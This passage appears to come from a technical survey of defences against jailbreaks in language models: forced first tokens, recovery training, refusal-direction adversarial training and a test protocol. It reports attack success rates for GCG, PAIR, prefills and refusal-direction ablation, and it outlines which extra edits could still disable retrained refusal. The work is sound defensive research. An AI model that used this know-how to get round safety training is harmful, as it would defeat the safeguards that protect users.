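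Each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the reply is, because the branch reuses the cache. Whoever runs the software can switch the checks off, so the method protects a hosted service but not a model whose weights are public.

### Forcing the first token of the reply

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, also use a token associated with refusal, but only as the first token of the reply. They collected 72 refusals from each model and counted the first tokens. Every refusal from Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B began with "I", as did 87.5% of those from Llama 2 7B, whose other refusals began with "As" or "It". Their method picks the first token of every reply at random, in proportion to these frequencies, and lets the model write the rest normally. For the question about the lights, it would usually put "I" at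 position 21.

Forcing a response to begin with "I" constrains the model only weakly, since the model can still refuse with "I cannot" or comply with "I would start with the switch". It mainly blocks openings such as "Sure", which many jailbreaks aim for. In the open model Vicuna 7B, forcing the token lowered the success rate of the suffix attack GCG from 98% to 0% and that of PAIR from 88% to 6%. Attacks that nest the request inside another task were harder to stop. One of them, ReNeLLM, still succeeded 46% of the time on Vicuna, 40% on Gemma 2 and 38% on Qwen2.5.

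Gu and colleagues tested whether any fixed opening would work by forcing responses to begin with the neutral word "Hi" instead of "I". PAIR then succeeded against Vicuna in 46% of cases, about midway between its success rates with no defence and with "I". Disrupting the planned opening evidently helps somewhat, and using a word that often begins refusals helps more.

The cost varied between models. HumanEval measures how many programming problems a model solves:

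| Model | XSTest refusals, normal | XSTest refusals, forced token | HumanEval, normal | HumanEval, forced token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.2% | 42.4% | 14.0% | 12.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 34.0% | 36.0% | 16.5% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% | 4.0% | 72.0% | 63.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0% | 20.8% | 58.5% | 51.8% |

Over-refusal in Gemma 2 rose by almost 9 percentage points, and Qwen2.5's programming score fell by a similar amount, although Gu and colleagues describe the side effects as small. Because a program can't begin with "I", they had to remove the introductory sentence from each answer before running the code. Forcing four tokens improved Llama 2's harmfulness score by about 3% but lowered its general usefulness rating by 23.5%, compared with a 1.5% drop when forcing one token.

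They also tried attacks designed for this defence, including suffixes optimised to produce a friendly continuation after "I". None succeeded on any of the four models. But the experiment used only 20 requests, so an attack with a true success rate of 14% would still have about a 5% chance of never succeeding. The suffixes were also optimised on Llama 2, so the other three models were not tested against attacks tailored to them.

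Forcing the first token and reinserting the header fail in different situations. Forcing the first token adds only about 2% to response time, but it has no further influence if the reply turns harmful later, and it does nothing against a prefill, which already supplies the first token. Reinserting the header can catch harm thousands of tokens into a reply, but some harmful text may reach the user before the next check. A service could use both, and Gu and colleagues suggest combining their method with safeguards that act later in the reply.

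### Training the model to recover

All of these methods leave the model's weights unchanged. Training can instead teach the model to refuse from states in which it would normally comply. Qi and colleagues did this with what they call safety recovery examples. Each consists of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and a refusal. The text is deliberately unnatural, with the answer breaking off mid-sentence and the refusal starting immediately.

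They further trained Llama 2 7B on 256 such examples, mixed with harmless instructions and the model's own earlier replies to them. The training minimised:

loss = 0.2 × average of −log P(refusal | harmful request, first k tokens of the answer) + 0.8 × average of −log P(earlier reply | harmless request)

Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. Attacks succeeded much less often afterwards:

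| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The prefills in this test were shorter than the longest ones in training. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 2 9B with the same kind of training on 500-token prefills, and it refused between 47.0% and 61.3% of the time, depending on the dataset. Without that training, the model refused about 1% of the time or less, so the training helped a lot, but it evidently didn't teach the model to refuse equally well at every prefill length. Fifty steps of training on harmless instructions also undid most of the gain, lowering refusals under a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%.

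The effect on over-refusal differed between models. Gemma 2 refused 12.8% of harmless XSTest prompts, down from 14.0%, but Zhang and colleagues found more over-refusal in Llama 2. Qi and colleagues found that Llama 2's win rate over a reference model fell from 51.8% to 49.5% on a benchmark of ordinary instructions.

### Training with the refusal direction removed

Unlike recovery examples, which change the text that the model continues, refusal feature adversarial training changes the model's hidden states. Yu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, compute a refusal direction at every layer, subtract it while the model processes some of the harmful requests, and train the model to refuse anyway. They subtract the direction only during training, and recompute it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests because training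 shifts it.

Their formula applies the subtraction to hidden states at the last token of the user's turn, but their description refers to the activations of the whole instruction, so it is unclear how many positions the edit covers.

They compared this with ordinary refusal training on the same data. The last attack in the table removes the refusal direction while the model runs, by setting its component to the average for harmless requests:

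| Model | Training | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | Removing the direction succeeds | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | ordinary | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | direction removed | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 97.6% |
| Gemma 7B | none | 61.4% | 38.4% | 92.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemma 7B | ordinary | 54.7% | 29.5% | 44.2% | 88.4% |
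| Gemma 7B | direction removed | 11.6% | 8.8% | 18.8% | 88.7% |

The gains against GCG and PAIR are the most informative because the training included neither attack, whereas the attack on the direction closely resembles the training. The training seems to increase over-refusal only slightly, but it included 150 XSTest prompts, so models might refuse other kinds of harmless prompts more often. Mistral 7B answered 92.4% of XSTest prompts before the training and 88.4% after it, the same as after ordinary refusal training.

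Some suffix attacks still worked on the retrained Llama 3, often by making it answer in Italian or very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues had computed the direction from standard English instructions and suggest using a more varied set.

Newer methods vary which refusal directions they remove during training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) ablates the refusal direction at randomly chosen token positions and also trains on replies that begin with harmful text, so the model has to recover refusal after changes to its hidden states and to the text. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the refusal directions a model already has, disables all of them, and trains the model to refuse without them, so that a new mechanism has to form. Repeating this could push a model towards refusing everything, so the training also includes harmless requests with helpful answers.

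### Why training against one edit leaves other routes open

Suppose a developer trained a model to refuse while an edit removed the refusal direction r̂ at the five template tokens and nowhere else. The training loss would fall as soon as the model refused under that edit, whatever route the refusal took. Any of the routes by which refusal can return after a template-only edit would satisfy it, and each has its own weakness:

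| Route that training could strengthen | What could still block it |
|---|---|
| r̂ at the request tokens | ablating r̂ at every token |
| another direction at the template tokens | ablating that direction too, or replacing the template values as TempPatch does |
| a refusal that starts after the first few words | steering the generated tokens |

Training might strengthen only one of these routes, and an attacker would then need only one more edit to disable it. Training on varied edits makes that less likely, because one remaining route is less often enough for the model to refuse. None of these routes helps against a persuasive rewording that makes the request look harmless.

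How a developer trains refusal also affects how widely it is spread through the model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared supervised training, training on reasoning that justifies each safety decision, and preference optimisation, in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B. They looked for refusal that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and safety behaviour that small, targeted edits can correct. No method achieved all three. These aims may conflict, because a small edit that can correct refusal might also be able to remove it.

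### A test protocol

Most of these experiments test a safeguard against one or two of the ways in which it could fail. A fuller evaluation of any safeguard that acts at particular positions would cover at least six conditions:

| Condition | What to vary | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Altered templates | the model's own template, no template tokens, another model's template, an extra newline | refusals and false alarms under each |
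| Long responses | harmful prefills of 0, 25, 100, 500 and 2,500 tokens | harmful tokens written before the safeguard acts |
| Reasoning | reasoning off and on, with checks in the trace, at its closing tokens and in the answer | harmful content in the trace and in the answer |
| Several turns | the same request alone, after harmless turns, and split across turns | detection at each turn, and whether the cache persists |
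| Adaptive attacks | attacks on the model alone, then on the model and safeguard together | successes for a stated number of attempts |
| Harmless borderline requests | alarming words, fiction, medical and security questions, strict output formats | refusals by the whole system, and quality of the answers |

Latent Guard computes its score at the last instruction token, and the causal mask prevents that token from attending to later ones. Changing the template tokens after the request therefore can't alter the score, but changing those before the request can. The safeguard that reinserts a header is more vulnerable to template changes because its probe was trained on one particular header. Its developer should repeat the template test whenever a new model version changes the markers.

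In the reasoning test, a forced first token would begin the reasoning trace rather than the answer, so its effect in an ordinary chat model is poor evidence of its effect in a reasoning model. A header probe is also harder to use there, because a trace may discuss harm at length before the model refuses. Stopping the model during that discussion would do no harm if it was about to refuse, but would wrongly block an innocent request that the model was still working through.

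Testers should state what an adaptive attacker can see and change. An attacker who can only send text might optimise it against both the model's refusal and the safeguard's score. An attacker who holds the weights can delete an external check, so only safeguards built into the weights are worth testing against such an attacker. Those tests should include further fine-tuning and edits at positions that the training didn't cover.

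A guard's false alarms matter most when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a guard catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 harmful requests and 198 harmless ones, so more than two thirds of the requests it blocks are harmless. Testers should also count refusals by the model and the guard together, because the model may refuse harmless requests that the guard would allow.

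The tests should also include the same safeguard at other positions. Comparing the safeguard with a probe at a random word of the reply, a forced neutral word, or training that ablates the direction at request tokens would show how much of the benefit comes from the chosen position and how much from having any extra check or training.
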